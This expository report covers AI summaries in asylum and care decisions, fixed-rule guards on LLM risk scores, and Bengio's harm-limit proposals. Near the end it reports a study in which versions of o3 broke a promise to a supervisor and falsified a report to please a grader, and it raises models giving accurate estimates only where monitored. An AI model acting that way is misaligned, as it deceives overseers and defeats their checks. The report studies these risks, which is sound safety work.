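The default score is also not a concept in the sense of these experiments, because anything that helps to predict default belongs in it. The research applies more directly to narrow inputs. Suppose the bank uses an AI model to rate from 0 to 100 how far illness explains an old default, and the supplier has trained the model partly on which customers later repaid. The rating might then rise for applicants who look creditworthy for any reason, and the bank's exception for illness would become a general exception for those applicants.

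The bank could guard against this by requiring the supplier to train the rating only on people's conclusions from the letters, without repayment data. It could also repeat the comparison that Margeloiu and colleagues made. Staff would rate a sample of files by hand, and the bank would check whether their ratings or the model's better predicted repayment. If the model's ratings did much better, the model might be using something other than illness, or it might judge illness from the letters more accurately than staff do. To find out which, someone would have to examine the files where the two ratings differed.

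The effect of correcting an input is more predictable under a handwritten rule than with a trained second stage. Under the rule, raising an applicant's recorded income can never turn an approval into a refusal, but with a trained second stage it could. Even under a handwritten rule, a correction can conflict with what the bank intended. Suppose the model reads all incomes 10% too low, and the bank has lowered its minimum income from 2,000 euros to 1,800 to compensate. An applicant who earns 1,900 euros is recorded as earning 1,710, and the rule refuses the loan, as the bank wants. If a clerk corrects that one figure, the rule approves the loan even though the applicant earns less than the 2,000 euros the bank meant to require.

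## AI-written summaries of case files

A bank can check a default score against whether the borrower later defaults. A summary is harder to check because it can mislead by leaving facts out, even if every statement in it is true. If a 50-page interview mentions a two-week detention once and the summary omits it, the detention never becomes an input to the fixed rule, and someone who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about it.

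The instructions for writing a summary rarely settle that choice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions to condense the "important points" of a simulated patient record into about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Which points are important depends on what the clinician will have to decide, and the instructions did not specify that.

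AI summaries are more likely to omit some facts than others. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested programs that turn consultations into notes and found that they left things out more often than they made things up. The programs most often omitted the patient's social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had described. A bank's exception for people who defaulted because of illness would depend on much the same kind of information.

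### The Home Office's interview summaries

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. A caseworker then decides the claim by applying legal criteria, such as whether the person has a well-founded fear of persecution. This is not strictly an input-only design, because no computed rule decides the claim. Unlike a fixed rule, a caseworker can read the transcript and make up for a poor summary. But the summary's tone and emphasis can also sway a caseworker, while they would not affect a rule that uses only numbers and ticked boxes.

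The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of AI-written summaries in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first period and 45 in the second. In each period, 15 others worked without them. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

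Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In a survey with only 26 usable responses, 23% of users (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries they received.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups. Similar proportions passed, and none of the recorded reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample size. The result also applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so it can't show what caseworkers would have done with the other 9%.

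The pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on outcomes. Suppose half of all claims succeed. Even a comparison of all 429 logged cases would have had a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25/334 + 0.25/95) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. If the summaries had turned one grant in ten into a refusal, the success rate would have fallen by five points, which the pilot could easily have missed. If they had changed some decisions in each direction, the averages might not have moved at all. To measure the effect properly, the Home Office would have to give the same files to several caseworkers, some with a summary and some without, and compare their decisions.

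The pilot's time logs also can't show how caseworkers saved time. The Home Office minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). They may have done so faster, perhaps because the summary had reminded them what the claim was about, or they may have skipped parts of the transcript and relied on the summary.

Caseworkers have some reason to skip reading the full file. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, carried out before most caseworkers had the summary tool. About 84% of respondents thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level.

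### After the national rollout

The tool became available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and specialists no longer read every summary first. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which describes an investigation by a British digital rights group, reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. It says 22% failed at a first assessment, and 30 of 56 failed at a second stage.

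The group restates the second result as 15% of the whole sample. It is unclear how the Home Office chose those 56 summaries or what counted as a failure, so neither percentage is directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, although both are higher. The group also estimates that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those months. If 15% of the summaries for those cases were unfit for use, about 10,500 files contained a faulty summary.

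Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The precision of an estimated error rate depends far more on the number checked than on the share. If the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, a 22% failure rate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000. The objection is stronger as a point about protecting applicants, because checking a sample does not protect those whose summaries nobody checked.

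For them, the remaining safeguard is the caseworker. Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by campaigners, that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since a person can read both documents without comparing them.

The investigation also found that the monthly average of initial decisions was about 42% lower after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. The tool evidently did not speed up the system overall, but staffing or the mix of claims could explain the slowdown.

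In March 2026, three barristers concluded in an opinion for Open Rights Group that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about the tool. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they argue that fairness requires the ministry to show applicants the summaries of their own interviews, which they are well placed to correct. They also warn that a caseworker who relies on a summary may fail to consider relevant evidence that the law requires them to consider. The opinion is not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group, which commissioned it, is a critic of the tool.

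The inspector may investigate this next. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspector's office asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year. The Home Office replied that AI tools do not decide claims and that it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations.

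### The same care notes for a man and a woman

A reader who compares one summary with one file may catch an error but will rarely notice a slant. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for one by changing a single fact. The study began with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London who needed care. Rickman produced a second version of each description in which a woman became a man or the reverse, and discarded pairs that differed in anything else. In the notation used earlier, a fair summariser g would satisfy

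g(notes, woman) = g(notes, man)

apart from words such as "she" and "he".

Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. The other two were small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024. BART and T5 treated men and women somewhat differently, while Llama 3 showed no significant differences in its choice of topics or words. Gemma showed the most differences, as these counts from its summaries illustrate.

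| Words in Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |

The overall differences in health terms are modest, about 5% and 8%, but individual pairs can differ much more. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "health complications". In another, the man was "unable to access the community", while the woman could manage her daily activities "despite" her mobility and memory problems.

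The gap arose mostly because Gemma left out or blurred facts about women, not because it invented diagnoses. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added one that was missing from the notes. A reviewer could therefore check every sentence in one of these summaries against the file and find no errors.

These models are small and much less capable than current ones, and the notes were at most 500 words long. The difference between Llama 3 and Gemma is probably the more lasting result. The two models are similar in size and age but behaved differently on the same notes, so an organisation can't assume a test of one model applies to another.

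### How wording could change who qualifies for care

Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, but they could. Suppose a clerk reads a summary and ticks a box for each of five daily tasks the person cannot do, and the council offers home help to anyone with at least two ticks. "Unable to wash or cook" leads to two ticks. "Requires assistance with daily living activities", a phrase Gemma used for one of the women, may lead to none, because it doesn't specify a task or whether she could manage alone.

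Now suppose the summaries blur each inability of a woman with a probability of 5%, and never do so for a man. For a woman who is unable to do exactly two tasks, the chance of losing at least one tick is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Among 200 such women, about 20 would lose their help. A woman who cannot do three tasks would lose her help only if she lost two ticks, which has a 0.7% chance. The damage would therefore fall almost entirely on women just above the cut-off. The council's rule would treat men and women identically, and an auditor who checked the ticked boxes would find that the clerk had applied it correctly.

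In practice a care manager usually meets the person, which should correct some of this. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect the meeting to correct all of it. The summary may also affect how urgent the case seems before anyone visits.

### Whether summaries change readers' decisions

The better controlled evidence on how AI summaries affect readers comes from shopping. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 278 people read Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews. Both influenced opinions of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The order mattered most, because the source people saw first anchored their judgement, and only the customers' reviews could displace an existing anchor.

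Participants said they preferred the reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. In the Home Office's pilot, none of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision. They may have been right, but their impressions are weak evidence because people can underestimate this influence.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that in a University of California San Diego study, 83.7% of participants would buy a product after reading a positive AI summary, compared with 52.3% of those who read the original review. But MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers had looked for cases of extreme reframing, such as a negative review that became positive, and recruited only 70 people. The 31-point gap therefore indicates how much a badly distorted summary can matter,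 and can't be taken as the effect of a typical one.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), from the same project, measured how often distortion occurs. The models changed the tone of the source in about 22% of cases on average, and in about 6% the summary relied disproportionately on the beginning of the text. Such a summary would disadvantage an asylum applicant whose most important fact came up near the end of the interview.

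Shoppers have little at stake and no duty to read everything, so these effects may differ in size for caseworkers. The finding about order still suggests a simple precaution, which is for caseworkers to read the transcript before the summary. But pilot users valued the summary partly because it oriented them to the claim, and it can't do that if they read it last.

### Errors in facts that a rule will use

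When a clerk or a program copies facts from a summary into a form, a small error in the summary can become a wrong input. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists mistakes that reviewers found in summaries by a GPT model. One summary reported a negative examination as positive, and another described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. A doctor who reads the whole summary may notice such an error, but a billing or eligibility rule that uses only the form's entry for smoking history has nothing to compare it with.

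The most common invention in that list arose because some words were blacked out when the notes were prepared for the study. In 15 cases the model filled in the gap, for example with "headache". When filling in a form, a model should leave such gaps blank, because an empty box can prompt a clerk to look for the missing fact, while a plausible guess looks the same as a recorded fact.

Small error rates also add up. If a rule uses ten extracted facts, each correct 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the share of files with at least one error is

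1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Most of those errors may be harmless. Under the bank's loan rule, reading an income of 3,100 euros as 3,010 doesn't change the decision, but reading it as 1,300 leads to a refusal. A test that counts only how many facts the model got right therefore doesn't show how many decisions its errors change. To find out, the bank should run the rule twice on a sample of files, once with the model's facts and once with facts a person has checked, and count how many results differ.

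### Asking a language model for a probability

The bank could skip the summary and ask a language model to read the file and estimate the chance of default. The answer would look just like a credit model's output, but a confident percentage can still be poorly calibrated. The bank has to check the estimates against outcomes.

Suppose the model has scored 1,000 past borrowers. It gave 600 of them a 10% chance of default, and 12% defaulted. It gave the other 400 a 30% chance, and 20% defaulted. The average error, weighted by the size of each group, is

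0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points

The bank can correct this by treating a stated 30% as 20%. This works only while the model, the instructions and the mix of applicants stay the same, and the scores of the commercial models that Guo tested on conference papers changed drastically between versions. An asylum authority couldn't correct estimates of persecution risk this way, because it rarely learns what happened to the people it refused, let alone what would have happened to those it accepted.

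Checking only the average estimate can also miss a model's sensitivity to wording. For example, half the files might describe a repayment history as "34 of 36 instalments paid" and the other half as "two of 36 instalments missed". If the model estimates a 15% risk of default for the first group and 25% for the second, and 20% of each group default, its average estimate is correct. But a bank with a 20% cut-off would approve everyone in the first group and refuse everyone in the second. The bank would find the fault if it checked the default rate at each score separately. It would also find it by rewording the same file and asking the model again, a test that some researchers have applied to banking.

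Some language models choose differently when the same option is worded differently. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the safe option described as either lives saved or lives lost. They could first open up to four of seven cards with further information. Even with cards available, how often models chose the safe option differed by no more than ten percentage points between the two wordings in only 6 of 18 comparisons. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

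These were choices, not probability estimates, and the paper cites another 2026 study in which such framing had little effect on reasoning models. People also respond to the framing. Among students who opened at most one card, the two wordings produced a 19-point difference.

### People's summaries also leave things out

Defenders of AI summaries reply that the summaries would otherwise be written by busy people, who also make mistakes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives them some support. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention. Six doctors had also written their own notes on the cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes (58%) left out the same item as the AI draft. This suggests that many of the missing items were unimportant. It doesn't show whether doctors or the AI omit more overall, because the audit didn't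 look for items that only the doctors missed.

British asylum decisions were often poor before AI summaries came into use. According to Tuckett, 54% of the decisions sampled for quality in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome. In the Home Office's own analysis, 62% were satisfactory. Inspectors also found that some interviewers asked applicants to limit their answers. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would lack the facts that the applicant had no chance to mention.

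This is a good answer to anyone who would ban AI summaries for making any mistakes. But a caseworker who writes a summary has at least read the transcript, and may remember a detail the summary leaves out. If AI writes the summary, the caseworker may never have seen that detail.

There is also some evidence that AI summaries are more slanted than those written by people. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared the two for news articles, using 27 models, in *Frame In, Frame Out*. The models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning emphasis and omission that steer the reader's interpretation. The amount of framing varied considerably with the topic and with how developers had trained the model.

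### What the safeguards can catch

Linking each statement in a summary to its source passage makes false statements easier to find. The Home Office's designers left these links out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time as a result. But links only lead to passages the summary drew on, so they don't show the reader what it left out. They may not save time either. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors with summaries did not answer questions about patients significantly faster, and some ignored the summaries after noticing what seemed to be minor inaccuracies.

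Reviewers also need enough experience to recognise a false statement. The one fabrication in the emergency department audit described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced one kept it. This is only one case, but it is worrying for the Home Office, where Tuckett found that caseworkers typically left after about 11 months.

Comparing a random sample of summaries with the full files reveals omissions. The Home Office would need to check about 730 summaries to estimate a failure rate of around 22% to within three percentage points. It would need more to compare nationalities or types of claim, which the pilot was too small to do fully. Sampling can show that a model is unfit for use and which kinds of fact it tends to omit, so that caseworkers know what to look for in the transcript.

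A second summary could protect individual applicants if it tended to miss different facts. If each summary independently missed an important fact 10% of the time, both would miss it only 1% of the time. But if half of those misses had a cause that affected both summaries, such as the fact coming late in a long transcript, both would miss it about 5% of the time. Two summaries by the same model are likely to miss facts for the same reasons, so a second summary from a different model would probably help more. A caseworker could read the full transcript with particular care wherever the two summaries disagreed.

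An organisation can also use Rickman's method as a safeguard. It can change the gender or nationality in a sample of files, run the summariser again and compare the results, without deciding what a perfect summary would contain. It would need to exclude files where the changed fact matters to the case, as nationality often does in an asylum claim.

The most direct way to check an asylum interview summary for omissions is to show it to the applicant, who knows what they said. This would take time, and many applicants would need a translation. Applicants would also have an incentive to add helpful details, but the caseworker could check each correction against the transcript.

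If a fixed rule will use the result, the organisation can avoid a free-form summary. The council could have the model answer one question for each daily task, quote the passage that supports the answer, and write "not found" if there is none. A missing fact would then show on the form, and someone could ask about it before the rule runs. This works only for facts that the people who wrote the form thought to ask about.

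## Fixed limits applied to AI risk estimates in banking and AI agents

In May 2026 the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, published *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), an experiment in which fixed rules, rather than a language model, decided the clear cases. Each test used 300 synthetic compliance cases, such as credit applications, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Each case had a risk score from 0 to 1, a score for how complete the file was, an amount of money and up to five warning flags. The possible decisions were to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline, and each needed written reasons.

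In one arrangement, the model read a written policy and applied it by itself. In the other, a program first compared the case with fixed rules. Two of them were:

- if the risk score is above 0.9 and the case has a sanctions flag, decline;
- if the completeness score is below 0.15, defer.

If a case has a risk score of 0.95 and a sanctions flag, the program declines it without using the model. Such rules decided 33% of the cases in the basic test, and the model decided the rest. The second arrangement had three other safeguards, including one that rejected very short or repetitive reasons and one that produced three candidate decisions for the model to choose from.

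### What changed under the fixed rules

A deferral helps the person reviewing the case only if it explains what is missing. One deferral by the model referred to "the complexity of the situation" and a possible need for more information, but didn't specify what information. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González called a deferral empty if it scored too low on either of two checklists, one for specific details and one for explanations.

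| Measure | Written policy alone | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Empty deferrals | 27% | 7% |
| Agreement with the correct answer | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| The same, with information removed from the files | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Decisions that changed when the case was reworded | 33% | 26% |

The measure of agreement is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for answers no better than chance. A model that always chooses the most common answer has a coefficient of 0, even if its share of correct answers is high. For example, if 80% of cases deserved approval, a model that approved everything would be right 80% of the time.

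The fall in empty deferrals is uncertain because the model rarely deferred under the written policy. The 27% figure for that policy has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, roughly what a sample of ten deferrals would give. The difference was not statistically significant in the basic test, but it was significant when files had information missing (45% against 9%).

The model also didn't write better deferrals under the fixed rules. About 41% of those it still wrote were empty. The overall rate of empty deferrals was 7% because the rules produced roughly four out of five deferrals, and the researchers gave all of these a perfect score by convention. They argue that the rules' template always includes the score, the cut-off and what would change the result. One such message gives the file's completeness as 0.112 and the minimum as 0.15. This is better than "complexity", but the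 reviewer still can't tell from it which document to ask for.

The results for rewording were similar. The rewording reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk, but kept every number. A rule that uses only the numbers can't change its result, so all the changes must have come from the 67% of cases left to the model. Among those, about 39% of decisions changed (0.26 / 0.67), which is no better than the 33% under the written policy. The rules reduced the number of cases in which rewording could change the decision, but didn't make the model more consistent in the rest.

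### Rules with trusted inputs

The correct answers in this experiment also came from rules. A scoring program marked cases with a risk above 0.85 as "decline" and those below 0.3 as "approve", and it also used the flags and the completeness score. The fixed rules used the same quantities, which gave them an advantage they might not have had if an experienced compliance officer had set the correct answers. The researchers classed about 60% of the cases as legitimately ambiguous. The cases were synthetic, so nobody could check whether a transaction had turned out to be criminal.

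It is also unclear how much of the improvement the rules caused. The share of correct decisions rose 49 percentage points, from 42% to 91%, but the rules decided only 33% of the cases. If these figures cover all 300 cases, the rules can account for at most 33 of the 49 points, even if the model would have got all of those cases wrong, and the other safeguards must account for at least 16. The researchers switched off the other safeguards one at a time, but never the fixed rules, and they report no accuracy figures for these tests.

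The test with missing information shows how much the rules depend on their inputs. The researchers lowered the completeness scores by 30% to 70% and deleted one or two flags per case. A rule that declines risky cases with a sanctions flag will miss a case whose flag has been deleted. But the drop from 0.88 to 0.29 somewhat exaggerates the failure, because the correct answers were set before the information was removed. If the full file called for a refusal, deferring the incomplete file counted as a mistake, even though it may have been sensible.

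The most important limit of the Santander experiment is that a random generator produced the risk scores. Both the rules and the answer key relied on those scores being correct, whereas in the loan example the AI model produces the score. The experiment is good evidence that applying a rule to trusted inputs can be more reliable than having a language model apply a written policy, but it doesn't test whether an AI model can produce trustworthy inputs. The experiment also used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, and newer models may follow a written policy much better.

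### Scores and rules for AI agents

Developers are also combining rules with model scores to control AI agents, systems that carry out actions such as changing files or sending data. Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent*, describe a program that checks what a web browser is about to send to a site. A model estimates only L, the likelihood that sending the data would conflict with the site's privacy policy. A written formula then calculates the risk:

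R = L × S × T

S reflects how sensitive the data are, who will receive them and why, while T reflects how transparent the policy is. The program compares R with two cut-offs to decide whether to send the text, rewrite it to remove personal details, or block it.

The written factors, S and T, limit how much the model's estimate can affect the decision. In an invented example, the program blocks a text when R reaches 0.5. If S × T is 0.4, the program doesn't block the text even when the estimate is 100%, but if S × T is 0.8, it blocks the text at any estimate of 62.5% or more. People can therefore give the model more authority over medical data than over a favourite colour, and anyone can see from the written factors how much authority it has.

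A second design, by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, examines an agent's whole plan before the first step runs. It has nine fixed rules, on matters such as permissions, budgets and irreversible actions. A simple statistical model adds a risk score based on features of the plan, such as its length and whether it deletes anything. The central part of the policy is:

- two or more critical violations: block the plan;
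- one critical violation and a score of at least 0.75: block the plan;
- one critical violation and a lower score: ask the user to confirm.

The score can turn a block into a question for the user, but a plan with two critical violations stays blocked whatever its score. On 128 synthetic plans, the system chose the right response 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the rules alone. It was no better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, so the gain came entirely from choosing more suitable responses. The 64% may be too high. The 300 training plans and 128 test plans make up the whole collection of 428, so the 63 plans used to choose the cut-offs must come from the training or test set.

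The score did not improve results on another collection, in which harmful and harmless requests often call for the same tools. Those requests differ in what the user intends, which neither the rules nor the score measures. A person writing a tenth rule about plans would face the same difficulty.

### A limit on the probability of harm

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors have proposed a more general version. A model estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and a fixed limit blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In the notation used for the loan rule, the input s is the estimated probability of harm, and f is "block if s is above C".

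*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. The paper calls it a Scientist AI because it would develop theories to explain its data and use them to make predictions. When another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety instruction. If the estimate exceeds a fixed limit, the action does not go ahead.

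The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). It addresses cases where several theories fit the data but imply different levels of danger. The system weights each theory by its probability given the data. For example, an agent might propose deleting old files from a bank's server, where the harm to avoid is losing a record the bank still needs. The numbers below are invented.

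| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The backups work | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| The backups often fail | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| Somebody has switched the backups off | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The weighted average is 0.000945, so a limit of 0.001 would allow the deletion. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is twice the limit. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and block the action if

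max P(harm | theory, data, action) > C

where the maximum is over the plausible theories. To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the second theory stays, because 0.34 is more than 0.1 × 0.99. The third goes, because 0.01 is less than 0.1 × 1. The highest remaining probability of harm is 0.002, and the system blocks the deletion.

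The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, this maximum is never lower than the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. It holds if

α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any data)

The true theory must therefore be among the candidates from the start, with a weight above zero. The system must also calculate the weights correctly, and somebody must define harm in a form the theories can predict.

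The condition on α can be very strict. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and the operator wants 99% confidence, α must be below 0.00000001. The system then has to include many theories to which it assigns a tiny probability, and it blocks an action if even one of them predicts a high risk of harm.

Bengio and colleagues observed this tradeoff in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Actions earned rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the system blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the cautious method sometimes performed slightly better than the simple weighted average and sometimes slightly worse.

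### Small risks across many actions

In the same game, even a guard that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 0.1. An action with a 10% risk passes such a limit, and 25 of them in a row lead to at least one explosion with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

A stricter limit has the same problem if the agent acts often enough. With a limit of 0.001 per action, 10,000 permitted actions could cause up to

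10,000 × 0.001 = 10

expected harms, even if every estimate is perfectly calibrated. The figure is 10 only if all the actions are right at the limit. If their average risk is a tenth of that, the expected number is one. An organisation that would accept an expected 0.1 harms over the 10,000 actions needs a limit of 0.00001. It could also add up the estimated risks of all the permitted actions and stop the agent when the total reaches 0.1, which would leave room for an occasional riskier action.

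*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the limit for a single answer from a threshold for the extra risk over the whole period of use. The paper thus recognises the problem, but it uses the second threshold to judge the predictor in a proof, not to stop the system when the running total of risk gets too high. The guard still applies the limit for single answers.

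That limit is also relative, because it restricts how much an answer may raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer. A limit that lets the odds double would allow an increase from 0.01% to 0.02%, or from 10% to about 18%. An operator who thinks in terms of an absolute risk, such as "one in a thousand", would have to convert it into a different relative limit for each situation.

### Who sets the limit

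The 2025 paper says the system would allow or block actions "based on our risk tolerances", but "our" could refer to the developer, the customer, a regulator or the public. The 2026 paper says people should define which harms to prevent. It calls this a very difficult question about values and does not try to settle it.

By the break-even calculation used for the loan cut-off, a limit of 0.001 suits someone who considers one harm as bad as 999 successful actions are good. A company that earns money from each action while its customers suffer the harm will tend to prefer a higher limit than those customers would, much as the European bank's bonuses gave its loan officers a reason to favour approvals.

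The published limit is also only part of the policy, because an engineer could change the system's decision by changing α while the limit stays at 0.001. In the example of the bank's files, the system blocks the deletion when α = 0.1. When α = 0.5, the second theory no longer counts as plausible, because 0.34 is less than 0.5 × 0.99. Only the first theory remains, so the system allows the deletion.

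People also have to decide what happens after a block. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and says that other situations need separate analysis. For instance, an agent that manages a hospital's power supply may ask to start the emergency generator. Blocking the request over a 0.2% risk of fire could be far more dangerous than allowing it. The rule would have to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting, so it would need two estimates from the model instead of one.

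One way to involve people is to have the model report a range for the risk. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that a guard could use the upper end of the range to decide whether to go ahead, abstain or defer. If the model puts the risk of a deletion between 0.0001 and 0.004, a guard with a limit of 0.001 would not let the deletion go ahead, even if the most likely value is 0.0005. The model would then influence how many cases reach a person, because wider ranges lead to more referrals.

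### Who checks the estimates

Lenders can test a default score against thousands of loans, but harms with a probability of 0.001 rarely occur in a test. If 3,000 comparable actions cause no harm, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.001, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. Checking a limit of 0.00001 the same way would take about 300,000 harmless actions. No such test can show that a harm will never happen. The tester also never learns whether a blocked action would have been harmful.

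Language models' stated probabilities can also change with the wording of a question, so the comparable actions would have to include the same action described in different ways.

*AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing a Scientist AI inside a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. Independent verifiers would have less reason than the operator to accept convenient estimates, but they would still need something to compare the estimates with, such as the rate of less serious incidents that happen often enough to measure.

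Some limits don't need an estimate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A program can check "Never transfer more than 1,000 euros" by reading the amount, but no known algorithm can decide whether an output breaks "Never cause harm". The proof supports using hard information wherever a rule can express the concern, and estimates for the rest. It doesn't show how often a guard will be wrong in practice, so an imperfect one may still be worth having.

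*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different objection: if a guard has to be as intelligent as the untrusted system it oversees, it is unclear why anyone would use that system at all.

### Models that seek their grader's approval

Even a well-informed model may give poor estimates if it learned in training to aim for something other than accuracy. Developers often train language models by having an automated grader score their outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training leads a model to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else.

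This is normally hard to detect, because a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the developers want what the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs by training copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other's described the reverse.

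Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
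|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, had a similar result. So did some tests of simple programming style choices, though in others the increase was small or uncertain.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming settings they tested. The researchers did not ask the models to estimate the probability of harm, but the results still give a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

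Suppose a developer trains a harm estimator by rewarding it when expert reviewers agree with its answers. A model that optimises for approval would learn to predict the reviewers' opinions. Its estimates would be accurate where the reviewers are right, but too low where they overlook a danger, even if its data contained signs of that danger. It would still do well on any test that the same reviewers mark. Epic's first sepsis model had a comparable fault, because its training target reflected the cases that doctors had recognised.

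A fixed limit can't correct this, because the rule uses only the reported number. A score labelled "probability of harm" may contain other information, as with leakage in concept models. Testing the model after training might not reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a deployed model as a grader too, so a model could report accurate estimates only where it expects somebody to check them.

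### What the proposers reply

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues would remove the reward that causes this problem. Training compares the predictor's answers with a fixed body of data and never rewards an answer for the effects of using it, such as pleasing a user or getting an action approved.

The data would also separate facts from claims. If a supplier's brochure calls a program safe, the data would record only that the supplier wrote this. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true, and could explain the brochure by the supplier's wish to sell. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply repeating what people say.

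The paper then gives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would push the total extra risk above the agreed threshold despite the guard:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × K

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error before training begins, and K is the most that training could multiply that share. If, to use invented values, R were one in a million and K were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors about safety. They expect K to be small because training never rewards such coordination. The bound follows from the assumptions, but someone would have to establish R and K for an actual system.

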